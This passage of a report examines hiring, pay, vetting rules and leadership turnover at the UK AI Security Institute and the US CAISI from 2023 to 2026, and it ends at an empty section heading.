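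In August 2025 Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became the department's interim director general for artificial intelligence. His new responsibilities included the institute, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly the AI chief of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* called this "a transitional time", partly because Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had just taken on a second role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

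Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete took over. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that de Zoete was a technology investor and founder who had advised a previous prime minister on AI and helped set up the institute. The institute thanked Beaumont for guiding it through "rapid growth". This farewell message suggests that hiring continued under an interim director, though it is weak evidence of how much Beaumont contributed to the growth.

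In September Leung announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances and become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her move took someone who had helped build the research team since 2023 out of daily management. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, provided some continuity, as he had been at the institute since it began and had led its research teams as deputy director.

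A larger upheaval had come in July, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the institute's parent department. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This brought the institute closer to the prime minister, and that kind of influence had attracted some of its first recruits. But it also put people who had been promised the freedom of a start-up under a new parent department.

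Hogarth openly warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The warning deserves some weight because an organisation's chair would normally try to reassure staff at such a moment, but he was talking about civil servants in general, not reporting that researchers had left. Raconteur also cited industry estimates that the reorganisation could use up six months. If that was right, the disruption would have lasted until early 2027, just as the institute was working out how to spend its £120 million.

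### Hiring in late 2026

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings, four of them for specific jobs: an engineering lead for the human influence team, a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, a leader for work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, and a research engineer or scientist for a red team that tests alignment. Three of these four were senior or leadership roles, which may mean that the institute found experienced people harder to hire than junior ones, though four listings are too few to be sure.

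The other four were "expressions of interest", which let candidates put their names forward when there is no fixed vacancy. They covered the core technology team, the cyber and autonomous systems team, a project on controlling AI agents and investigating what they have done, and the post of research director. Each could lead to several hires or to none, so the eight listings are a poor guide to how many people the institute was looking for or how fast it was growing.

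The institute was looking for a research director at a time of turnover among its senior scientists. Of the three research directors it had in early 2024, only Chris Summerfield was still on the AI Security Institute's list of leaders on 22 November 2026. The other research director on the list was Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind research scientist who had worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to find better algorithms. The institute may have hired him through the October search, or it may have appointed him separately and still wanted another research director. The list did not include a chief technology officer to succeed Leung, and that post had not been on the job board in October.

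Recruiting was still "a challenge" in May 2026, the *New York Times* reported in the article that The Indian Express carried. Many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they did not intend to stay permanently. If a typical tour lasted two years, an institute with 100 technical staff would have to hire about 50 people a year, or four a month, to stay the same size. That is more than its average net growth between May 2024 and July 2026, so the institute could have a fairly large number of job openings even if it were no longer growing.

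TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute lacked the expertise, infrastructure and access to examine the weights of frontier models for signs of danger. Geoffrey Irving did not rule out asking the companies for weights again if the institute built a team able to study them.

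## Pay, nationality and vetting rules at the UK institute

The UK institute pays its researchers well above normal civil service rates by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered £65,000 to £135,000. The website that carried this advert also listed a senior software developer job at HM Courts at £54,358 to £66,670. The institute still pays far less than the leading AI companies. Some of its jobs are open only to people who have lived in the UK for years.

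### How the allowance works

A researcher's base salary is a standard civil service amount for the grade. The allowance raises it to the total the institute has decided to pay, which depends on the role and the person's experience. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it as they like.

The employer's pension contribution depends only on the base salary. DSIT's *UX Engineer*, a 2024 advertisement for someone to design and build software interfaces, offered a starting salary of £85,000 with a pension contribution of £11,473, which was 27% of the £42,495 base. The same rate on the whole salary would have been £22,950.

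The contribution had risen to 28.97% by 2026. It goes towards a defined benefit pension, which pays a retirement income based on salary and length of service. Private employers usually pay into an investment fund instead, so their employees' pensions depend on investment performance. The civil service pension is generous by comparison, but a researcher who leaves after two years has earned only two years' worth, calculated on little more than half of their pay.

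The allowance dates from the institute's first weeks. In November 2023 The Stack reported that the institute was advertising jobs with salaries of £85,000 to £135,000. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000 at the time. A safeguard analysis lead would get a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The institute offered senior research scientists the same terms in 2024.

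By the end of that year the institute was also advertising a lower band starting at £65,000. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised a Level 7 salary of £145,000 in *Research Scientist*, for work on chemical and biological risks. The table compares that advertisement with the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, from July 2026.

| Level | Total pay, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, July 2026 | Allowance, July 2026 |
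|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Base salaries rose, but the institute cut allowances by the same amounts, so total pay did not change. At Level 5, for example, £5,815 moved from the allowance to the base salary. A new recruit gained only a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 a year at the 2026 rate. Senior researchers could earn up to £135,000 in November 2023, and that was still the top of Level 6 in September 2026, after almost three years of inflation.

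### Who approves the pay and the hiring

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, for any new appointment with total pay above £174,000 or a bonus above £25,000. Allowances count towards the total. For senior civil service posts, the minister has delegated these decisions to the civil service's chief operating officer.

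All the institute's standard bands are below that threshold. Its advertisements do not name the person who approves each allowance, but they refer to an "internal benchmarking process", so the institute probably has considerable influence over these decisions. The institute also excludes these jobs from the government's usual pay framework for digital and technology specialists because, it says, they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

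The institute can pay a few people above its bands. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) offered to consider more than the £105,000 to £145,000 that senior technical staff generally earned. If total pay exceeded £174,000, the institute would have to justify it and allow at least three weeks for a decision.

That is slow for this job market. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted were used to starting work within a week of applying. The Commission regulates civil service hiring, which normally requires an open competition. In 2024 the institute asked it for a faster method, and the two worked out a pilot of "class approvals".

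Under a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a selection process that includes technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then hire several people without seeking approval for each one, as long as it reports whom it hired. The Commission later let the institute hire more people this way and extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the institute hired by this route, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include the head of alignment, several software engineers and a senior research scientist. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. Advertisements in 2024 had offered contracts of 12 to 24 months, whereas AI companies usually hire researchers without an end date.

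Pay Band 2 is the civil service grade for directors. Research engineers appear on the list because the Commission counts people by salary as well as grade. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for a new head, *Director AISI*, listed a salary range starting at £100,000, which is less than the £105,000 starting salary of a Level 5 researcher.

### Pay at other employers

A mid-level researcher at the institute is probably at Level 4, since senior technical staff generally earn at least £105,000. In 2026, the Level 4 salary was £85,000 to £95,000, plus a pension contribution of about £13,700.

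The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a nonprofit that also recruits AI researchers in London. In October 2026 it offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, a senior post for someone with an international reputation who would lead a team and help to raise money. A mid-level researcher there presumably earns less than £96,000, so probably no more than a Level 4 researcher at the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute might well put a distinguished scientist at Level 6 or 7 and pay up to £30,000 more than the Turing, although the Turing's post is permanent. Nonprofits that specialise in AI safety may pay more than the Turing because they compete more directly with AI companies.

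The institute's pay is harder to compare with that of AI companies in London, because they do not always advertise their salaries. The Stack found in 2023 that London-based Google DeepMind promised only "competitive" pay.

OpenAI advertised a safety research job in San Francisco in May 2026 at $295,000 to $445,000 (£233,000 to £352,000), according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The researcher would protect models against tampering with their training data, build tools to interpret their reasoning, and track how far the models were automating OpenAI's research. IBTimes UK described this as pay for a senior engineer, so the fairest comparison is with the institute's Level 7. OpenAI offered 1.6 to 2.4 times as much. If a London company paid a third less than OpenAI, its lowest salary for such a job would still be about £155,000,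 or £10,000 more than Level 7.

Anthropic's safety fellowship paid £3,050 a week, according to the same article. That would be about £159,000 over a full year, also more than the institute's highest standard salary.

AI companies can also pay people in shares, which the institute can't. Some of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. In a $2 million package with a salary of $445,000, shares and bonuses would make up 78% of the total. The proportion may be much smaller for a typical mid-level researcher.

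Shares are also hard to value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A researcher who joined that spring could not know what their shares would be worth when they could sell them.

### Who can apply

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it sponsors their visas. In its September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, it encouraged people of any nationality to apply to join a team that tests safeguards against misuse.

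This policy is more generous than the one in 2024. That year's advertisement for software engineers listed the standard civil service nationality rules and ruled out visa sponsorship. It still encouraged foreigners who didn't qualify to apply, because the institute might be able to take them on secondment from their employer or another organisation.

The standard rules still apply to non-technical jobs, such as those in policy and operations. In July 2026, for example, AISI advertised for a "pay and reward lead". The job was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, certain Turkish citizens, and people from the EU and four other European countries who had settled or pre-settled status, or had applied for it. AISI again offered no visa sponsorship.

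An American engineer could therefore get a job at the institute and a visa for it, but an American policy analyst already working in London on a temporary visa could not be hired. A German policy analyst who first moved to London in 2024 would usually be ineligible too, because settled status is mainly for people who lived in the UK before 2021. A Canadian with a work permit could apply.

These restrictions cover a large part of the institute. In its June 2026 advertisement for a director, the institute reported approximately 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. A few months earlier, it had given a total of around 250 in *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. By either total, perhaps half of its staff were in non-technical jobs.

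Everyone also has to pass security checks, and these can exclude people whom the nationality rules allow.

| Check | UK residence usually needed | Jobs at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline personnel security standard | Not stated | All |
| Counter-terrorist check | At least 2 years | Required for the pay and reward lead; eligibility preferred for most technical jobs |
| Security check | At least 2 years on the careers page; 5 years for the security engineer | Required for the director and the security engineer |
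| Developed vetting | At least 10 years | Required for the chemical and biological research scientist |

The institute prefers members of its misuse red team to be eligible for a counter-terrorist check but does not require it, so a researcher arriving straight from California could join. That researcher could not take the 2025 job on chemical and biological risks, which required developed vetting, a clearance the institute described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Developed vetting also depends on time spent living in the UK, so even a British biologist who had spent the past decade at an American AI company might not have qualified.

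The requirements for a security check, the middle level of vetting, are inconsistent. Based on the careers page, someone who had lived in London for three years would seem to qualify, but the advertisement for a security engineer said five years were "normally" needed, which leaves some room for exceptions.

The institute usually offers to put candidates through vetting after it has chosen them. But for the deputy director of talent and operations, it considered only people who already had an active security check, which must have ruled out nearly everyone who had never worked for the government or one of its contractors. The deputy director would lead the recruitment of researchers from AI companies, so experience of hiring at one would have been useful.

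### Conflicts of interest and later jobs

The institute tests models made by companies that used to employ some of its staff. A researcher who still owns shares in one of those companies could lose money if its model did badly in a test, and one who hopes to return to the company might not want to upset it.

Civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work. Their department can, for example, tell them to sell shares or keep them off certain projects. When they leave, the government's Business Appointment Rules may require them to get permission for a new job. The department can make them wait before starting it, or ban them from lobbying the government for a time.

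Ian Hogarth's agreement to sell his AI holdings is the best-documented conflict-of-interest case at the institute. Much less is known about how the department treats ordinary researchers. The 2026 advertisements for the misuse red team and the security engineer do not mention shareholdings or restrictions on later jobs, and the department does not appear to publish how often it has made an institute researcher wait before taking a new job.

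A wait would protect confidential information, since somebody who has tested one company's unreleased model might know about weaknesses that would interest a competitor. But a researcher leaving a 24-month contract could lose about £116,000 by waiting six months for a job at the lowest salary in OpenAI's range. That is more than a year's pay at the top of Level 5. If the department often imposed waits of that length, few people from AI companies would want to join.

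Secondments would solve the pay problem but worsen the conflict of interest. Under the Treasury's rules, an AI company could lend the government a researcher and continue to pay the whole salary, however large, without the Chief Secretary's approval. That researcher would be testing AI models while on an AI company's payroll. None of the institute's 15 appointments on the Commission's list was a secondment, although the list includes secondments to other parts of government.

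### Can the mission replace the pay?

Jade Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024). She thought the chance to shape how governments deal with AI was worth it. She also believed that decisions about AI systems should be made outside the companies, by a body that represented the public. She worked at the institute full-time for almost three years.

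The misuse red team's advertisement mentioned former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the institute's staff. Public service evidently persuades some people to accept much less than they could earn at a company.

But the institute has never tried to recruit these people on ordinary civil service pay. Without the allowance, a Level 5 researcher would have earned £61,620 in 2026. The evidence supports only the claim that a sense of mission can make up for earning perhaps half of a company salary. Some recruits may also expect to recover part of the loss later. Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant, told The Stack that people with security clearance become more valuable to companies and can earn more on future projects. She recruits for such jobs, so she had some reason to make them sound attractive.

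Looking only at the people who joined can also overstate the mission's appeal. The Commission's list leaves out anyone who accepted a post but withdrew before starting, and the institute does not publish how many people refuse its offers. Anyone who refused might have cared just as much about AI safety but had children or a mortgage to pay for.

The institute's hiring suggests that pay remained a problem. It was hiring a pay and reward lead to work on the technical allowance and on keeping staff, both of which AISI described as "top priorities" for its director and chief technical officer. The job paid £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical salary. The deputy director's duties included "closing", or getting candidates to accept an offer.

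Information on how long people stay is incomplete. Geoffrey Irving officially started in April 2024 and was still chief scientist in August 2025. By November 2026 the careers page listed him as a former chief scientist, so he stayed for between 16 and 31 months.

The team's size is weak evidence about how many of the other staff left. The institute had a "100-person technical team" in August 2025, according to its advertisement for a research director, and still reported "over 100" a year later. It kept hiring during that year, so a fair number of people may have left, although "over 100" is too vague to be sure.

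The 15 people on the Commission's list will provide better evidence. If they started around when the department reported their appointments, their contracts will end between April and October 2027.

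## Hiring and departures at the US institute

The US institute needed the same kind of researchers as the UK institute but had far less money to attract them. It had 20 to 25 staff in the summer of 2024. Donald Trump's return to the presidency the following January put their jobs in doubt. Most seem to have stayed, at least at first. But by November 2026 the institute had lost at least three directors and had no permanent one.

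### A small office inside NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. President Joe Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, and leading companies had promised to let the government test their newest models before release. The institute was to design and run those tests.

The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, whose scientists specialise in measurement and technical standards. NIST had a strong reputation for careful, neutral work, but it had never tested general-purpose models for dangers that nobody had yet observed. The offices, which TIME called "moldy", did not help attract researchers.

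Accounts of the institute's early funding differ. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set it up. But Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who was about the fifth person to join, said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, he said it had relied on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, so its staff was always very small (Reich, 2025).

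Both accounts could be true if "up to" $10 million meant that NIST could spend some of its existing money on the institute. But NIST had little to spare, and Axios reported that it was asking Congress in April 2024 for $65 million for its work under the executive order.

The institute's budget did not grow afterwards. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put it at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

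### The first leaders

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute's director and chief technology officer in February 2024 and five more leaders on 16 April. Most details below come from the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Name | Role in 2024 | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | The White House |
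| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

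Four of the seven already worked for the federal government, which probably made them quicker to appoint. They also knew how to get things done in government. Campbell had managed internal operations for 300 staff, at least twelve times as many as the institute had that summer. Latonero had worked on the executive order and, in an earlier job at NIST, on its guidance for managing AI risks.

Russell, a social anthropologist, had spent more than a decade running research programmes for the government's defence and intelligence research agencies. Reich was to handle relations with civil society groups, and he told his audience at FAR.AI that he was not a technically skilled safety researcher. Christiano was the only one of the five April appointees whose official biography included a job at a frontier AI company.

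These seven people made up around a third of the institute that summer, which left fewer places for people who could run tests. A new government body needs managers and diplomats, and this one had to launch an international network by November.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. While he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, he pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on those comparisons to give answers people prefer. The method became a standard part of making chatbots.

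Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He also launched the evaluation project that became METR, whose work was close to what NIST now had to learn. As head of AI safety, he was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on how to reduce the risks.

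In March 2024, before the official announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if he got the job. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and to longtermism, an offshoot that gives priority to humanity's distant future. The staff reportedly feared these associations would compromise the institute's objectivity.

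Critics of effective altruism argue that its concern with AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from problems people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation. Companies and governments rely on NIST's standards partly because they consider the agency neutral, so this worry made particular sense there.

The other complaint was about the hiring procedure. VentureBeat's sources said the appointment came directly from Raimondo, and one alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the process without telling staff. In December, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for research grants connected to the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

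Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano in the same article, calling him "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required NIST to address. That seems right if Kaushik meant designing tests of AI models. But Christiano was not a biologist or chemist, so he would have needed other experts to judge whether a model's advice on making a weapon would work.

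Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists' apprehension about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment was going to drive the best people out of NIST. But he disagreed about the speed, writing on X that a quick hire was something to celebrate because the order's deadlines required one.

When the appointment was announced in April, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, told Axios that Christiano was exactly the calibre of expert the institute needed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the appointment showed that the Commerce Department was serious about dealing with AI risks in a "neutral, and balanced way". The department had given Axios the news exclusively, so it may well have arranged these endorsements. They are good evidence of Christiano's standing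 among foreign policy experts, but neither Rice nor Cuéllar could speak for NIST's scientists.

The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not specify whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it named no scientist who had. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before any of them replied. A press article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the report "controversial" and the opposition "rumors". (The headline was wrong about the job, too, since Kelly ran the institute.)

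Some people at NIST probably disliked Christiano's appointment. Two sources could not show much more than that, and two unhappy scientists would not have amounted to the "internal crisis" that VentureBeat described. Raimondo appointed him anyway, and he was still head of AI safety more than two years later.

### Hiring routes and pay

Reich joined on loan from Stanford, which continued to pay him. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". US law lets universities, foundations and some other outside bodies pay for people to work full-time in the federal government. Reich most likely joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

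The institute was short of money, so an employee it didn't have to pay was very useful. The arrangement also gets around federal pay limits. However, it lets an outside organisation decide whom it will pay to work in government, which matters more when the organisation is a foundation with views on AI policy than when it is a university giving a professor leave. People on loan also return to their regular jobs. Reich was using his sabbatical and left after nine months.

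Another option was direct hiring, which lets an agency appoint a qualified person without first rating and ranking all the applicants. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, approved it for several types of AI job at the end of 2023. VentureBeat did not name the method used to hire Christiano, but a direct hire could easily have looked "rushed" to scientists who were hired through ordinary competition.

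Agencies can also appoint people for a fixed period. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, suggested something similar when he told a House committee that the institute, by then called US CAISI, should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He admitted that this was difficult because experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector.

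The main federal pay scale stopped at $191,900 in 2024, and agencies generally need special permission to pay more. The UK institute's highest standard salary was close, at £145,000, or about $184,000. But an American institute has to recruit in a market where salaries are higher. The safety research job that OpenAI advertised in San Francisco in 2026 started at $295,000, excluding any shares, which was over $100,000 more than the federal limit two years earlier.

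Reich described a team retreat in the summer of 2024 at which someone thanked everyone for giving up higher pay in industry. He objected that they were working for the government of the world's most powerful country "on the most consequential technology of the 21st century", and that turning down a start-up to do so was no sacrifice. This is a good recruiting argument, but it was easier for Reich to make because Stanford was paying his salary.

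### Technical staff at the end of 2024

The best headcount for that year comes from Reich's recollection of the retreat, where the whole team was "like 20, 25 people." A number of new staff were starting at the time. Tony Wang, an affiliate of FAR.AI, was among those who joined around the middle of that summer.

Five of the seven leaders had jobs in management, strategy or outside relations. If they all attended the retreat, at most 15 to 20 of the others there were technical, and probably fewer, since some are likely to have done policy or administrative work. Allowing for a few more arrivals in the autumn, the US institute probably had 10 to 20 technical staff at the end of 2024. The UK institute probably had about 50 by then.

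The small team was taking on more work. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In October Biden issued a national security memorandum directing it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, according to TIME. Classified work requires staff with security clearances, which further reduced the pool of possible recruits.

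### The threatened dismissals of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This did not abolish the institute, but it removed the document that explained the institute's purpose.

Reich had left three days earlier. He had seriously considered staying, but said he left because he had other plans for the rest of his sabbatical and didn't know what would happen to the institute. Kelly left in early February, as Kowatek's *US AI Safety Institute could face big cuts* noted later that month.

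Then the administration began dismissing recently hired staff across the government. Federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, when an agency can dismiss them far more easily. On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that everyone on probation at NIST expected to lose their job imminently, and that the institute was "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees were at risk of dismissal. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, so Fortune wrote that the cuts might end the institute.

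The cuts turned out to be much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. None of the 73 were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices that ran a subsidy programme for computer chip factories. At most 31 could have come from the institute, and they would have been administrators or policy staff.

In a talk on 12 March, Reich said that, to the best of his knowledge, the cuts had not reached the institute and the "vast majority" of the people hired under Biden still worked there. Kelly and a few others had left by choice. Reich had been out of government for two months and was relying partly on what former colleagues told him, but his account fits the dismissal figures, and he had no obvious reason to make the new administration look good. He still worried that a blunt cut to probationary staff might wreck the institute by accident.

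The threat may have harmed recruitment more than it harmed the existing team. Anyone who accepted a job at NIST that spring would have started on probation, having just seen how easily the government could dismiss probationary employees. An AI researcher who chose NIST over a company would have accepted both lower pay and less job security, though stability is normally one of the government's advantages as an employer.

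### A new name in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become US CAISI, which stayed inside NIST. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security.

The political message changed more than the technical work, and somebody hired in 2024 to test models for dangerous abilities would have had much the same job afterwards. US CAISI was still supposed to make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It gained a larger role in examining foreign systems, including checking them for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or get into a system.

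The institute's narrow focus on national security may explain why much of its technical team survived. Reich had argued in March that this focus would appeal to Trump's officials as much as it had to Biden's. The institute had never done much work on bias or consumer protection, subjects that would have made it an easier target.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) cited two sources familiar with US CAISI's role who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. The article also reported that many people in the field thought CAISI had some of the best technical talent in Washington.

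### Losing directors in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run US CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Pentagon had already effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February because the company refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

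Burns's removal was a warning to other candidates that a past job at Anthropic could end a government career within a week. Anthropic is one of the few companies that have trained researchers to evaluate frontier models. Its former staff now have good reason not to apply, and people at other companies may wonder whether their employer will be the next to fall out with the White House. The UK institute, by contrast, mentioned former Anthropic employees in its job advertisements to attract applicants.

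Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns within about a week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Fall had limited influence in the job. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models that summer, he was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, but US CAISI's own tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer.

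Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Kelly had left well over a year earlier, so the count implies someone else left the post before Burns arrived.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the institute's acting director. He was still running both organisations in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A temporary head who also manages a much larger agency is not well placed to recruit senior scientists, who would want to know who their boss will be in six months.

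In September, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrote that he had "served as" a senior technical adviser at US CAISI, which suggests he had left, but the OpenAI Foundation described his government job in the present tense.

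Either he had left US CAISI, which had then lost its best-known researcher, or he still worked there while helping to oversee safety at OpenAI, whose models US CAISI tests. The second case would be a far more direct conflict of interest than owning some shares, and the government would presumably have had to keep him away from any work on OpenAI.

### Money and headcount in 2026

US CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects. Transformer calculated that the UK institute had almost six times as much. The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one because it did not count the loan. Both ratios are consistent with a British budget of £66 million, or about $84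 million.

The loan covered only two years, so it was a poor basis for permanent hiring. Kratsios told the House committee that US CAISI could use more resources. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill to give it $20 million a year, although he thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the exact cost.

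The best guide to US CAISI's staff numbers is Transformer's statement that the UK institute had "more than three times" as many people. The UK institute reported about 200 staff in June 2026, so US CAISI would have had fewer than 67. If Transformer was counting only the UK institute's technical staff, of whom there were just over 100, US CAISI's total would be closer to 30.

US CAISI probably had between 30 and 60 staff in mid-2026, more than the institute had at its 2024 retreat. The Associated Press reported departures after the retreat but did not specify how many. The budget suggests the lower part of the staff range. At $250,000 each, 60 employees would use the full $15 million, but 35 would cost less than $9 million and leave some money for computing. More people could have worked there if universities or other agencies were paying them.

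| | US CAISI, mid-2026 | UK institute, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15 million | About $84 million |
| Staff | 30 to 60 (estimate) | About 200 |
| Staff per $1 million | 2 to 4 | 2.4 |

US CAISI therefore had at least roughly as many staff per dollar of funding as the UK institute, and possibly many more. This does not make it more efficient, because the UK institute also pays outside researchers and may give each of its own researchers more computing power. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of results. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their 2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by US CAISI.

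### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group led from the White House, to examine the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cyber security, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The recommendations should therefore be ready around the beginning of February 2027.

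Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that officials at US CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An October CNA headline was about officials moving to the White House, which would be a bigger change than an informal reporting line. The two former officials spoke anonymously, so it is unclear how many people were involved or whether anyone had changed jobs.

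Being closer to the president could help US CAISI recruit. Some people told the Associated Press that it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. US CAISI's researchers have had good reason to feel ignored, and access to the centre of government was one of the UK taskforce's main attractions in 2023.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Researchers would have particular reason to care, because they build careers on published work and the administration had already stopped US CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June. An evaluator who can neither publish results nor see them influence a decision would have trouble justifying the pay cut to herself or a later employer.

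Government testers also have new competitors for staff. The AI companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety pact in September promised to use outside auditors, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting independent evaluation firms. These firms will want the same evaluators as US CAISI and can probably pay them more. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would still have if companies set up or hired their own evaluators, a question that would also matter to candidates choosing between the two employers.

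Clayton has little time to provide one. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that he would also run that office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. The Force may yet recommend a larger US CAISI, but by that date it had not changed the center's budget or given it a permanent leader.

### Exposure to a change of government

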